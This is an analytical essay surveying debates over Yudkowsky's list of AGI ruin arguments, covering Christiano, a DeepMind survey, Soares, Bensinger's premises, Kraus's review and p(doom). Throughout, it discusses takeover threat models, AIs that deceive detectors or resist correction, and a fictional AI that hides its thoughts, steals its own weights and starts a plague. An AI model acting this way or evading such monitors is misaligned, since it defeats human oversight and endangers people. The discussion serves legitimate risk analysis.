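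Christiano answered that the question was whether an AI like that, with the wrong aims, appears before or after AI becomes superhuman, and that Yudkowsky had said little to support his view of the timing. He thought the language models of 2022 could pursue goals because they imitated people who pursue goals, and that they weren't imitating people in order to get something else. He said each stronger model of this kind would be weak evidence that the wrong-aimed AI appears later than Yudkowsky expected, and he invited Yudkowsky to make predictions. Companies have since added a lot of training by reward, so newer models don't test the disagreement cleanly. Still, within a few messages the two men had narrowed a sweeping claim about imitation to a question about timing.

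One commenter mentioned having privately written a list of disagreements that largely matched Christiano's. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked, and said that people who think they have solutions should talk about them. Another commenter responded by disputing item 19, in which Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to use training signals to make an AI care about particular things in the world rather than about its sensory inputs or rewards. The commenter objected that humans do care about dogs and other people, so the genome must somehow bring this about.

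A third person replied that nobody chose what humans would care about, whereas an AI's developers have to choose what it will care about and then get that result. After a few more messages, the two agreed that developers lack a connection they can steer. The example of humans counts against the broad claim that no connection is possible, but it does little to counter the narrower claim that developers lack one they can steer.

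Another commenter described their own view as Christiano's with much shorter timelines. Christiano had guessed a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of a singularity, meaning an overwhelming AI-driven transformation of the world. The commenter thought that if Christiano raised the 2030 figure to 50%, most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky would stay the same, but he should expect faster progress, less competent governments, fewer useful warnings and less alignment research, and so a significantly higher chance of doom. Someone could therefore agree with Christiano about nearly every item and still reach a very different probability of doom, because the items leave out timelines, which affect many of them at once.

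### Eight people at DeepMind

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (Victoria Krakovna, August 2022) reports how eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, graded the list. They anonymously rated each item on a scale from agree to disagree and added comments. All eight had read the original at some point, though some answered from summaries of one or two sentences.

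| How the eight responded | Items |
| --- | --- |
| Most agreement | Human ability is no ceiling for AI (1). An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2). Abilities spread beyond the tasks people wanted (8). Some problems appear only in dangerous settings (14). Training toward a goal doesn't instil it (16). Nothing reliably measures whether an output is aligned (18). Accepting correction doesn't come naturally to an AI that pursues goals (23). AIs search options people can't foresee (28). Human weaknesses make containment hard (36). |
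| Most divided | Sixteen items, including these: the world can't just decide not to build AGI (4), weak AI isn't enough (5), there are no weak pivotal acts (7), people can't check any output powerful enough to save the world (30), and a group of very intelligent AIs can act as one (35). |
| Most disagreement | A pivotal act is necessary (6). People confuse two approaches to alignment (24). Nobody knows how to train others to notice lethal problems (39). A world that survives would have a plan by now (42). |

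Nearly all the items with the most agreement describe obstacles. In several of the items that divided the team, and in two of the four it mostly rejected, Yudkowsky rules out a way of escaping doom or says what escaping it would require. Christiano similarly accepts that powerful unaligned AI would be deadly, but objects when Yudkowsky says that experiments, AI assistants or human checking won't help.

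Krakovna cautions that people often agreed with an item as stated but disagreed about how much it adds to the risk, and that many of these cases ended up as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". In item 26, for example, Yudkowsky says that discovering that an AI plans to kill people doesn't show how to build a stronger one that doesn't. One respondent mostly agreed, but thought such a discovery would completely change the debate among AI laboratories. On item 27, about training an AI until a detector finds no hostile thoughts, another mostly agreed but found the item misleading. The respondent thought the training might produce either a deceptive AI or an aligned one, but that Yudkowsky had written as if the AI would definitely be deceptive.

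Krakovna concluded that it would have been better to ask for two scores, one for agreement with the statement and one for agreement with what it implies about risk. She later hoped somebody would run such a survey, and as far as she knew nobody had. Without the second score, a "mostly agree" can't be used to calculate the probability of doom.

The respondents' comments also show how the items depend on one another. One person agreed that weak AI is insufficient, assuming that the world can't cooperate to avoid AGI. Another agreed with items 8 and 9, provided that weak AI is insufficient. Some agreed that there are no weak pivotal acts, but only if a pivotal act means a single powerful action that changes the whole situation at once. The respondents added these conditions unprompted, and a survey that averaged their ratings would lose them.

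Eight volunteers from one company can't represent the field. Their cruxes are more useful than their ratings, and include how powerful a system has to be to save the world, whether AI abilities will grow smoothly, and whether AIs will be able to help with alignment before they can deceive people in sophisticated ways. About a year later, Krakovna thought deception was lagging a bit behind usefulness, though this could change. She was also somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation.

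### Grading the list again in 2026

In April 2026 a LessWrong user called lc, who isn't an alignment researcher, went through the items again in *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*. lc still agreed with most of them and gave many just a check mark, but came away with a distinctly worse opinion of Yudkowsky's case. lc objected that arguments that sound concrete rely mostly on vague phrases such as "sufficiently powerful".

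In item 12, for example, Yudkowsky says that operating at a highly intelligent level is a drastic change from operating at a less intelligent one. lc agrees, but points out that methods for aligning GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. Each set of methods only has to work until developers reach the next model, and they can improve the methods along the way. Whether that succeeds depends on how far developers can get before the methods fail, which the item doesn't estimate. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that getting a bit further doesn't save anyone if the AI eventually sees that it would do better by turning on people. Another commenter added that the danger might stay near zero for many versions and then jump, even if ability grows steadily.

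lc also rejected item 8, one of those the DeepMind team had agreed with most. In it Yudkowsky says that whatever an AI learns for the tasks people want readily carries over to tasks they don't want. lc argued that when companies train an AI to write software, it gets better at software much faster than at everything else, so they could also train it for safety work such as catching other AIs that cheat. A critic replied that software engineering is exactly the kind of ability people should fear, and that the only good way to make large gains in one field is to improve the AI in all of them. A third participant leaned toward lc's view, having seen less carryover than expected from the first models trained heavily by reward.

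By the end they were arguing about how much training on one skill improves the others, which is a narrower question than item 8 and has a numerical answer. lc was sure that AI companies had measured this and wished someone who worked at one would say what they found.

### When most items are right and the conclusion is wrong

A reader can consistently accept most of the list and still doubt that doom is nearly certain. Suppose a reader accepts every obstacle, so that doom is certain unless people find a way around them. The reader sees three possible ways: countries cooperate to delay AGI, weak AI helps people end the danger, or AIs do alignment research that people can check. The reader gives each a 20% chance of working if the earlier ones fail. The chance of doom is then 0.8³, or about 51%, although the reader disputes only a handful of the 43 items. For the chance of doom to reach 99%,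 the reader would have to give each way only about a 0.3% chance of working.

So which items a reader rejects matters much more than how many. Adding obstacles wouldn't move this reader, who is already certain that the obstacles are deadly. A pessimist has to argue about the ways around them, and could say that 20% is too high or that the three are likely to fail together. For example, if the countries that can't cooperate are also the ones that wouldn't listen to careful researchers, the failure of the first hope should make the others less likely. Soares made an argument of this kind that summer.

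### Soares on threading the needle

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted in July 2022, Soares argues that humanity has only a narrow path to survival. He was answering people who kept telling him that he seemed to think catastrophe required a narrow path, and that they couldn't see how he was so confident it would happen. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI in our lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse.

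He sorts the things that have to go right into three groups. The first is about the state of the world. There has to be some way to use an early AGI to keep the world from being destroyed, a leading organization has to know about it and accept it, that organization needs enough time to build and align the system, and governments must not interfere. The second is about the technical work. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work without a real AGI to study. The third is about the organization that gets there first. Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, its staff have to spot warning signs, and the technology must not leak.

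There are about sixteen conditions. If survival requires all of them, any single failure is enough for ruin, which is why Soares calls the case disjunctive. This is also why he isn't impressed when someone removes one danger. If sixteen independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is about 1 in 65,000, and making one of them certain only doubles that chance.

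Soares doesn't do this multiplication, and he asks whether he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy he warns others about, but in the other direction. He accepts that the conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. He also says that some can make up for others, so that a good enough technical solution might not need a well-run team. He adds that however many problems he lists, his estimated probability of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

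Say, for example, that there is a 10% chance that humanity will be competent about AGI, in which case it meets each condition with a probability of 98%. Otherwise it meets each one with a probability of 50%. The chance of meeting all sixteen is then about 7% (0.1 × 0.98¹⁶), and the incompetent case adds almost nothing. The average chance of meeting each condition is about 55%, and raising that average to the sixteenth power gives less than 0.01%. Doubling the list to 32 conditions lowers the 7% only to about 5%.

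In this example, the result depends almost entirely on the 10% chance of competence and little on the length of the list. Someone who put competence at 50% would get a 36% chance of survival without changing any other estimate. Soares says much the same about his own view. He knows of only one thing that could defeat his whole argument, which is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He finds this unlikely because of how the US government handled Covid, which he says included banning private tests, and because so little of the AI field works on alignment.

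A commenter on his post objected that he had left out the premise that an early AI with bad goals would defeat humanity. Every route to ruin on his list depends on this premise, so his argument requires both that alignment fails in at least one way and that the resulting AI defeats humanity. Someone who gives the premise a 60% chance can't put the total chance of ruin above 60%, however many ways alignment can fail.

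A defender gave reasons for thinking the premise nearly certain. Evolution never selected human brains for doing science, and the average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head in under a second. In Go, only about a year passed between an AI's first win against a human professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* also gives a disjunctive argument for this step. An AI that can do science and engineering has many possible advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and many of these would be enough on their own for it to outperform humans quickly. This makes it more plausible that an AI will outperform people, but whether it could also defeat them depends on what they, and any other AIs they control, are doing at the time.

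Another commenter complained that Soares hadn't dealt with familiar reasons for hope, such as a frightening accident followed by a huge effort to prevent a worse one. Soares mentions warnings only to say that, after Covid, it is wishful thinking to expect them to wake people up. The defender said the post was mainly for people who knew how pessimistic MIRI was but couldn't understand why it called the danger disjunctive. The post does explain that, but it is less useful to someone who understands the word and doubts the conditions, because Soares says little about why each one is necessary.

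### Twenty-four changes at once

*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, by the LessWrong writer Zack Davis, makes the charge of a reversed fallacy more forcefully, in a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and a more hopeful character called Simplicia. Doomimir says it makes no difference whether AGI arrives gradually, because nearly all AIs that seem aligned while they are weaker than people will still want to kill people once they are stronger, and by then nobody can correct them. Simplicia agrees that this could happen but asks why it is so likely. She argues that neural networks work only because training favors simple solutions that carry over to new cases, and that engineers on land also build machines that work in aircraft and submarines.

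Doomimir asks whether those machines would work in space, or inside the sun. Suppose two dozen things change when AIs become stronger than people. Even if developers foresee three quarters of them and prepare a solution for each, some solutions will fail on the first critical try, and problems nobody foresaw will also arise. He says human beings can't succeed at this kind of task in real life.

Simplicia wonders if this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If each of 24 changes independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. For that combined chance to be 90%, each change would need about a 99.6% chance, which sounds absurdly confident when considering one change at a time. If 90% is right, the mistake is treating the changes as 24 independent problems.

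Her comparison is with AIs that make pictures. A network that learns from enough pictures learns what hands look like, what birds look like, which colors go together, and so on, all in the same way, so these aren't separate problems. Someone who treated them as separate could have argued that such an AI was hopeless because nobody could solve them all at the first attempt, but picture-making AIs exist.

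Even if everyone agrees on 95% for each change, the chance that they all go well could be anything from 0% to 95%, depending on how the changes are related. Item 15 of the 2022 list is awkward for Doomimir here, because in it Yudkowsky says that a fast gain in ability may break many safeguards at once. Safeguards that tend to break together also tend to hold together, so at 95% each, the chance that nothing breaks is higher than the 29% it would be if they were independent. Doomimir could reply that 95% is far too high, but that would be a different argument.

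Doomimir tells Simplicia only that her question is stupid, and she asks the audience instead. One commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter thought Yudkowsky and Soares had identified real mistakes, but that many people on LessWrong had remembered only the name.

The same commenter then suggested a way to tell whether the 24 changes are separate. If developers notice and fix three problems one after another, people should become *less* confident that they will prevent the fourth before it happens. If the developers prevented each problem before it arose, or the system never had any, there is more reason for hope. This test is better than Doomimir's answer because it connects the disputed probabilities to something people can observe. It isn't conclusive, because an AI that hides its problems also looks like one that has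 none.

Another reader objected to the comparison with pictures, since the first image generators were terrible and people could improve them step by step because a bad picture does no real harm. The objection is fair, because Simplicia has shown that many requirements can share one solution, but not that anybody would find it without failing first. However, she had already suggested testing AIs and correcting them while people still can, and Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot this way. The disagreement is therefore again about how much people can learn before the first critical try.

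In a further reply, a commenter questioned whether that moment has to come. As people get better at controlling AIs, an AI that could kill everyone today may be too weak to do so in a few years. If defenses keep improving fast enough, no AI will ever be able to. The commenter thought this about as shaky as the hope of solving alignment in time, but it is a separate reason for hope and doesn't require any of the 24 changes to go well.

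### The fallacy in reverse

A writer who posts as TFD describes the general mistake in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone who wants an outcome to look likely can list many ways for it to happen and overestimate the chance of each a little. If no two of them can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their chances. Ten ways that each really have a 3% chance add up to 30%, but rating each at 6%, which sounds just as modest, gives 60%.

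TFD rarely sees people do this sum. They call a case disjunctive and leave the overestimate implicit. This makes the mistake harder to catch than Silver's, since he wrote down his 50% for each stage and others could check the arithmetic. TFD adds that a disjunctive argument goes wrong only if someone has overestimated the parts.

A commenter replied that disjunctive arguments are just conjunctive arguments about the opposite claims, so both are open to the same errors. Someone else doubted that the two are so alike, because people who multiply probabilities usually assume that the events are independent, while people who add them assume that only one can happen. The first commenter answered that people usually estimate each route's chance assuming the earlier ones haven't happened. Calculated that way, the total for the ten routes is 26% if each has a 3% chance and 46% if each has a 6% chance,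 so the exaggeration is still large.

The method also applies to routes with a shared cause. If ten ways for an AI project to go wrong all come from careless management, and the first few haven't happened, the managers are probably more careful than expected and the remaining risks should be lowered. Simply calling the case disjunctive leaves out this adjustment. Soares does better because he names the shared cause and says how bad he thinks it is.

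Christiano writes that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive too, and in a sense are more so than the fears, because people will almost certainly be trying to solve alignment, while AIs will be trying to cause trouble only if people have already failed at a significant part of it. He adds that much of the chance of survival can come from easier worlds, where fewer things work against people. TFD's warning applies to his argument as well, because several of these hopes may depend on the same thing, such as researchers learning enough from weaker AIs.

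## David Chalmers's request for premises and a conclusion

Disputes about whether doom has one route or many would be easier to settle if the pessimists listed the claims their conclusion follows from. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, asked on Twitter where he could find a canonical source for the argument for AGI ruin, preferably with explicit premises and a conclusion.

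Rob Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, answered that people's actual reason for expecting ruin is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", not a crisp deduction. The observations that most influenced them differ from person to person and may be hard to identify. He set out premises anyway, to organize the discussion and let readers say which ones they wanted to examine. He didn't wait for his colleagues at MIRI to endorse the result, so it is his own version of the argument, not an official one.

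Yudkowsky also replied to Chalmers, but according to *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (JonathanErhardt, 2023), the two partly talked past each other. Chalmers asked several times how the considerations fit together and said he saw "no clear central chain of reasoning". Yudkowsky pointed him to lists of considerations. Chalmers eventually suggested a formulation himself.

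Yet Yudkowsky had written a short numbered case seven years earlier, and Bensinger recommended it to Chalmers as a place to start.

### Four statements for Bryan Caplan

The economist Bryan Caplan had challenged people who fear some disasters and not others to explain the difference, and had named unfriendly AI as one disaster he thought unlikely. Yudkowsky (2016), in *So Far*, responded with four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied:

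1. Intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
2. An AI can hurt people without hating them (instrumental convergence). For example, one that only wants paperclips can use their atoms to make more.
3. AIs may gain ability very fast, or end up far more capable than people, or both.
4. Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem that people have to solve.

Yudkowsky then gave four reasons why the problem might be hard. One was the comparison with rockets that he later used with Shah. Another was that nobody can repair the design once the part that receives repairs has failed, as with a probe to Neptune. He also said that something intelligent may be searching for holes in the safety measures, as in cryptography, and that the people building AI have no immediate incentive to work on these problems.

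In a reply also titled *So Far*, Caplan (2016) went through the four numbered statements. He agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice and accepted all of statement 2. He rejected statement 3 "in spirit", saying he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived within ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before the ten years were up. Reading statement 3 literally, he said there is a "possibility" of such rapid gains in every scenario, so he wished Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame.

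Caplan objected that statement 4 did not follow from the premises. He thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since humanity isn't automatically nice either. To reach the conclusion, he thought, Yudkowsky needed to replace statement 1 with the claim that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found that claim plausible, but only because he thought many governments would build such AIs on purpose, and this scared him no more than existing un-nice governments did.

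Caplan had found a real gap. Statement 1 is that an AI *could* have any goal, and statement 2 is about what it would do with a goal that leaves people out. Neither covers how likely an AI is to have such a goal. Because the statements were numbered, he could locate the gap and propose a fix in a few sentences.

Yudkowsky also listed reasons AGI might turn out well. People might start to treat the issue very differently, alignment might be much easier than it looks, or safety methods for weaker systems might carry over surprisingly well to superhuman ones. He said such an outcome "wouldn't be extremely surprising", which is much milder than the 2022 list.

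### Bensinger's five premises

Bensinger's argument concerns "STEM-level AGI", an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. His first three premises describe what will happen "as a strong default" without alignment breakthroughs, and the third also assumes no breakthroughs in global coordination.

1. STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation, and don't value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill all humans if they can.
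2. STEM-level AGIs won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will scale up early STEM-level AGIs until these understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
4. If premises 1 to 3 are true, and breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come before STEM-level AGI, then early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come in time.

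He concludes that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans. "Early" means within five years of when a developer correctly recognizes that it could build such a system within a year.

Premise 2 fills the gap that Caplan found. Premise 4 makes the argument valid simply by stating that the conclusion follows from the other premises, which lets readers see where Bensinger gets from three strong defaults to "very likely". Bensinger finds this step fairly obvious, but notes that someone could grant all three defaults and still deny that they are jointly strong enough. He suggests he could respond by defining "strong default" as strong enough to make premise 4 true. Nobody could then reject premise 4, but premises 1 to 3 would become harder to accept. Suppose "very likely" means at least 90%. If the three defaults and the absence of breakthroughs each had a 90% chance, given the ones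 before, the chance that all four hold would be only 66%. Each would need a chance of about 97% for the total to reach 90%.

The first three premises share the clause "absent alignment breakthroughs", so someone who expects researchers to solve the problem can accept all three and reject only premise 5. Carlsmith recommended roughly this when he said to turn a shared cause into a premise. But Bensinger doesn't seem fully committed to premise 5, which is that breakthroughs are very unlikely. In his notes he only "weakly" predicts that there won't be any. He also calls the premise a lot stronger than the conclusion requires, because a breakthrough could happen and still not be enough.

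A premise closer to his view would therefore say that *sufficient* breakthroughs are very unlikely. He would then have to add "sufficient" to premises 1 to 3 as well. That would make them much easier to accept, and nearly all the disagreement would be about premise 5.

Bensinger breaks the first three premises into ten smaller claims. He supports premise 1 by arguing that STEM-level AGIs will pursue goals, that most goals favor killing humans if this can be done reliably and with few resources, and that developers will struggle to remove this motive from an AI strong enough for a pivotal act. He points out that the last claim is much stronger than the others. The others imply only that the most careless developers will build something dangerous, whereas the last implies that the most careful probably will too.

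Under premise 2, he argues that AIs won't share human values unless somebody tries to instil them, and that instilling all of them in one of the first AGIs is practically impossible. Developers might fall back on instilling just enough to prevent a catastrophe, or on getting an AGI to perform a pivotal act safely, but he argues that both are also very hard. Under premise 3, he argues that if some early developers can build a deadly AGI, many soon will be able to, and at least one will do it.

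He says that many of his supporting arguments serve several premises, so where he puts them is partly arbitrary. How he sorts the 2022 list is still informative. He cites each of its first 33 items under at least one of the ten claims, and 26 of them under the claim that developers won't be able to make an early AGI's goals safe enough. A reader could find all 26 convincing and still have little reason to accept the other nine claims. This is another reason not to treat ratings of the items, like those from the DeepMind team, as ratings of the conclusion.

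### Objections to the premises

One commenter complained that the whole argument depends on an ambiguous definition of "STEM-level AGI", which could compare the AI with an average person, a genius, or all of humanity. The commenter also asked why humans, if they count as STEM-level, can't already perform a pivotal act. Another commenter objected that STEM is a domain, not a level.

In the comments on *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger explained that by "STEM-level AGI" he meant an AI at least as productive as a human scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a hard science. He guessed that the right comparison might be the top 5% of Americans with STEM PhDs. He also offered a rougher test of whether the system would eventually build a superintelligence, given enough time. He thinks top human scientists would pass, while a million chimpanzees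 would fail even with billions of years. He said that the weakest STEM-level AGIs couldn't perform a pivotal act, but that much stronger systems would follow within a few years.

These answers help, but the argument needs the same threshold for AGI throughout, and moving it affects premises 3 and 5 in opposite directions. A low threshold makes premise 5 easier to accept, because AGI arrives sooner and leaves less time for breakthroughs. A high threshold makes premise 3 easier to accept, because an AGI is already closer to being able to kill everyone. Bensinger relies on rapid progress in the five years after AGI is invented to get from an AGI that is good at science to one that can kill everyone. Someone who expects this to take 30 years can accept his definition and reject premise 3.

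Another commenter thought premise 1 was overstated, arguing that an unaligned AGI would be indifferent to human survival but wouldn't want to kill people unless it was confident that it could replace all the human activity it depends on. For example, it would soon lose its electricity if it killed everyone who runs the power stations. Bensinger's condition that the AI lose little by killing people already partly allows for this, so the objection applies instead to premise 3, which should say that early AGIs will be able to kill everyone and then manage without them.

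The commenter doubted even the weaker version of premise 3, because making things that work in the physical world takes a lot of trial and error. Someone replied that humans spread into many environments within millennia, without waiting for evolution to adapt their bodies. A third person argued that extra thinking speeds up technology less and less unless experiments keep pace. They disagreed about how far intelligence can substitute for experiments, and none of them had a measurement.

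Bensinger's weakest support is for the claim that STEM-level AGIs will pursue goals. He wrote that he knew of no good source that fully captures the MIRI view on this. A commenter didn't know of one either and added, "I continue to regard it as the missing step." Bensinger argued that hard scientific work requires many things to go right in sequence, and that steering toward an outcome is a simple way to achieve that. He also argued that evolution produced both goals and science in humans without selecting for either. Another commenter objected that an AI that answers a question and then does nothing is obviously simple too, since people have already built one. Companies have since deliberately built agents because they are useful, so it now matters less whether goals would have appeared without anyone intending them.

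A more technical objection is that an AI can pursue goals competently without pushing hard in any one direction. It might prefer some outcomes to others but have no preference between many of them. The commenter who raised this granted that such an AI could still be frightening, but thought Bensinger's argument gets much of its force from assuming an AI that maximizes something.

Erhardt also tried to supply the premises and conclusion Chalmers wanted, in 16 numbered statements. Most concern utility functions, which give every possible outcome a score that an AI tries to maximize. His central argument is that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable way of choosing one will most likely produce a hostile one. He says gradient descent, the standard method of training AI by many small corrections, is unreliable, and concludes that AIs will most likely be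 hostile.

Writing out the steps shows where the argument could fail. A method can miss its target without resembling a random choice among all possible functions, just as an archer who rarely hits the bullseye can still usually land arrows near it. JonathanErhardt's argument requires training to miss by a lot, and his evidence is the same analogy with natural selection that Yudkowsky used with Shah. He acknowledges that not all of his arguments are deductively valid.

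### How much doubt five premises allow

Explicit premises also limit how far someone can doubt a conclusion while accepting the reasons for it. A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Someone who is 95% sure of each of five premises can have at most 25% doubt about the conclusion, so they have to be at least 75% sure of it.

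This calculation doesn't assume that the premises are independent, whereas multiplying 0.95 by itself five times does. The minimum applies even in the worst case, where no two premises are false together. Under the same rule, two hopes at 60% each had a joint probability of at least 20%.

| Confidence in each of five premises | Chance that all five are true, if independent | Guaranteed minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
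| 99% | 95% | 95% |
| 95% | 77% | 75% |
| 90% | 59% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 0% |

Skeptics who give each premise a 95% probability therefore can't call the conclusion far-fetched. Five fairly solid premises still don't give pessimists near-certainty, since guaranteeing the conclusion a probability of 99% requires an average doubt of no more than 0.2% per premise. These probabilities for the conclusion are minimums, because it could also be true for reasons the premises leave out.

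Bensinger's wording weakens the guarantee a little because his conclusion is about a probability. A reader who is 95% sure of each of his premises has to be at least 75% sure *that ruin is very likely*. If "very likely" means 90%, and the reader sees no risk otherwise, their probability of ruin could be as low as 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68%.

### Kraus's three questions

Some later attempts to reduce the case to a few claims came from people who don't accept it. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Jakub Kraus argued that the risk depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds superhuman AI. He thinks the book settles none of these questions.

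On alignment, Kraus objects that the book relies on analogies, which can support either side. Yudkowsky and Soares list reasons why superintelligence could be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons developed out of lethal explosives, while superintelligence has so far developed mostly out of fairly harmless chat assistants. He also points out that no engineer supervised evolution or could pause it to run tests. His main reason for hope is that AI systems may be able to help with alignment research before they are dangerous.

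Kraus uses the book's own story to question whether the AI would win. In the story, an AI called Sable hides its thoughts, steals a copy of itself and starts a plague from a laboratory. Kraus observes that people could put an obstacle at each step. They could take warning signs more seriously, tighten security at AI companies and laboratories, and use cheap AI models to read everything a stronger one writes. This makes the story less inevitable, but Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence would find a route nobody had thought to block.

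Kraus's most useful addition is the question about what happens first. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its developers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found this seriously implausible. He is probably right about the testing, since AI companies already publish safety tests of their models, but those tests might not catch an AI like Sable.

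Kraus also asks why there should be a sharp gap between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could kill everyone. He thinks that without a sudden jump in ability, developers could keep using each generation to make the next one safer. Smooth progress would still lead to a first AI able to kill everyone, but if it differed only slightly from the one before, methods that had worked until then would be more likely to keep working.

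Kraus's three questions overlap with Bensinger's premises. The difficulty of alignment covers premises 1 and 2, whether the AI would win is part of premise 3, and what happens beforehand largely determines premise 5. But what happens beforehand also affects the other two answers, since years of careful work would make alignment easier and defenses better. Anyone who gave each question a separate probability and multiplied them would have to allow for this. Kraus doesn't multiply, and concludes that it is too early either for near-certainty or for skeptics to declare victory. Calling a question unsettled doesn't establish how likely each answer is, so his review is a better argument against 99.5%, a figure he says Yudkowsky once gave a journalist, than against 80%.

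### Checking a case made of evidence

According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90% of the book and disagreed with some of its reasoning, but considered its conclusions overdetermined, meaning there are more than enough reasons for them. A list of premises may not contain the reasons that matter most to someone like Byrnes. Bensinger made a similar point to Chalmers about people who expect ruin.

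A case like this can still be examined without premises, by calculating how much each piece of evidence changes the odds of doom. Evidence that is three times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't, for example, triples the odds. Suppose someone starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then finds four such pieces of evidence. If the four are independent, the odds rise to 81 to 4, or about 95%. But if they all reflect a single fact, such as MIRI's failure to design an AI that accepts correction, only the first counts, and the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

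So people who argue from many lines of evidence need conditional estimates just as much as Silver did. Silver made Trump's chances look too low by ignoring the links between stages, but ignoring the links between pieces of evidence for doom can make the risk look too high.

Some of Bensinger's evidence seems to come from separate sources. He quotes Soares as saying that alignment looks hard mainly because Soares has found it hard to work on. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger also cites the history of computer security, where robust software has nearly always lagged far behind software that merely works. These two pieces of evidence are largely independent, but both concern the difficulty of alignment and offer little evidence that an AI could defeat humanity.

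Bensinger writes there that each of his ten difficulties could be addressed individually, but that together they put people in "a very dark situation". Critics can test this claim by removing one difficulty at a time and asking how much the situation improves. Bensinger does this himself for timing. If he learned that AGI was 50 years away, he would still call it the largest single risk people face, but at 200 years he would be "outright optimistic". None of his five premises gives a date for AGI, so the explicit argument leaves out an important part of his view.

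## Requests for a probability of doom and for cruxes

People often ask pessimists for a p(doom) or a crux, as well as for premises. A p(doom) is a person's probability that AI ends in human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and the answers cover nearly the whole range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. Yudkowsky is close to certain of doom, but he wants people to stop asking for the number.

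### Yudkowsky's objections to p(doom)

The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint on X that he spent two decades yelling at people to stop trading made-up dates for AGI at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, he writes, they invented p(doom) and traded that instead. The post's author was surprised, having more or less assumed that Yudkowsky coined the term.

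Yudkowsky objects that a probability of doom should depend on what people do about AI, and that people who give the same number may have very different models of the world. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the probability of doom at 50%, and both think there is a 50% chance that governments will ban superhuman AI. Ana gives doom a 90% chance without a ban and a 10% chance with one, which averages to 50%. Ben gives doom a 50% chance either way, so he and Ana disagree about whether a ban would help, even though their overall probability is the same.

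He also thinks that people's intuitions about doom are rough and that forcing them into numbers may distort them, so he doesn't do this with his own. Most people haven't been trained in calibration, which means learning to be right about 70% of the time when they say 70%. Finally, he says people use the number as a badge, like an astrological sign, and that this makes it harder for them to think calmly about the factual questions that should come first.

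Ana and Ben could solve their problem by giving one number for each policy. A commenter who defended asking for probabilities makes similar estimates, of the chance of a bad outcome given certain facts about misalignment and a certain strategy for dealing with it. So Yudkowsky's first two objections are good reasons to ask for more than one number. Giving more numbers doesn't answer his doubts about intuition and calibration, which apply to Ana's 90% and 10% as much as to her 50%.

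Another commenter had often seen Yudkowsky say that numbers get in the way of thinking, but had never read a longer defense of this. The commenter wanted one that addressed the obvious benefits of numbers, such as being able to check them against each other. For example, someone might put the chance of doom at 5%, the chance that people build superintelligence at 50%, and the chance that superintelligence, if built, kills everyone at 30%. The last two imply that the chance of doom is at least 15%, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. The contradiction would be harder to notice if the same person had said "unlikely", "about even" and "quite possible".

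A commenter who sympathized with Yudkowsky answered that a number gives people very little information about the reasoning behind it. The commenter avoids putting numbers in LessWrong posts because about half the discussion would then be about the numbers. That is a drawback of publishing numbers, but a person could still use them privately to check their own views.

### A policy question instead

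Yudkowsky suggests asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Several commenters found this no clearer than p(doom). One asked whose policy he meant, since it could be a treaty, a rule made by American regulators, or something an AI company does. Another pointed out that if any of 13 different policies would work, none of them is necessary. A third couldn't tell whether "prevent" meant lowering the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero.

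One commenter defended the question by reading it as a request for a policy after which preventing extinction from AI would no longer be civilization's top priority, or close to it. The person who had been confused doubted that Yudkowsky meant this. Someone else objected that people who ask how to fix a door don't want to hear that a new hinge has only a certain probability of working. But a door is much easier to predict than the future. Asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for 50 years would have had the same problems as Yudkowsky's question.

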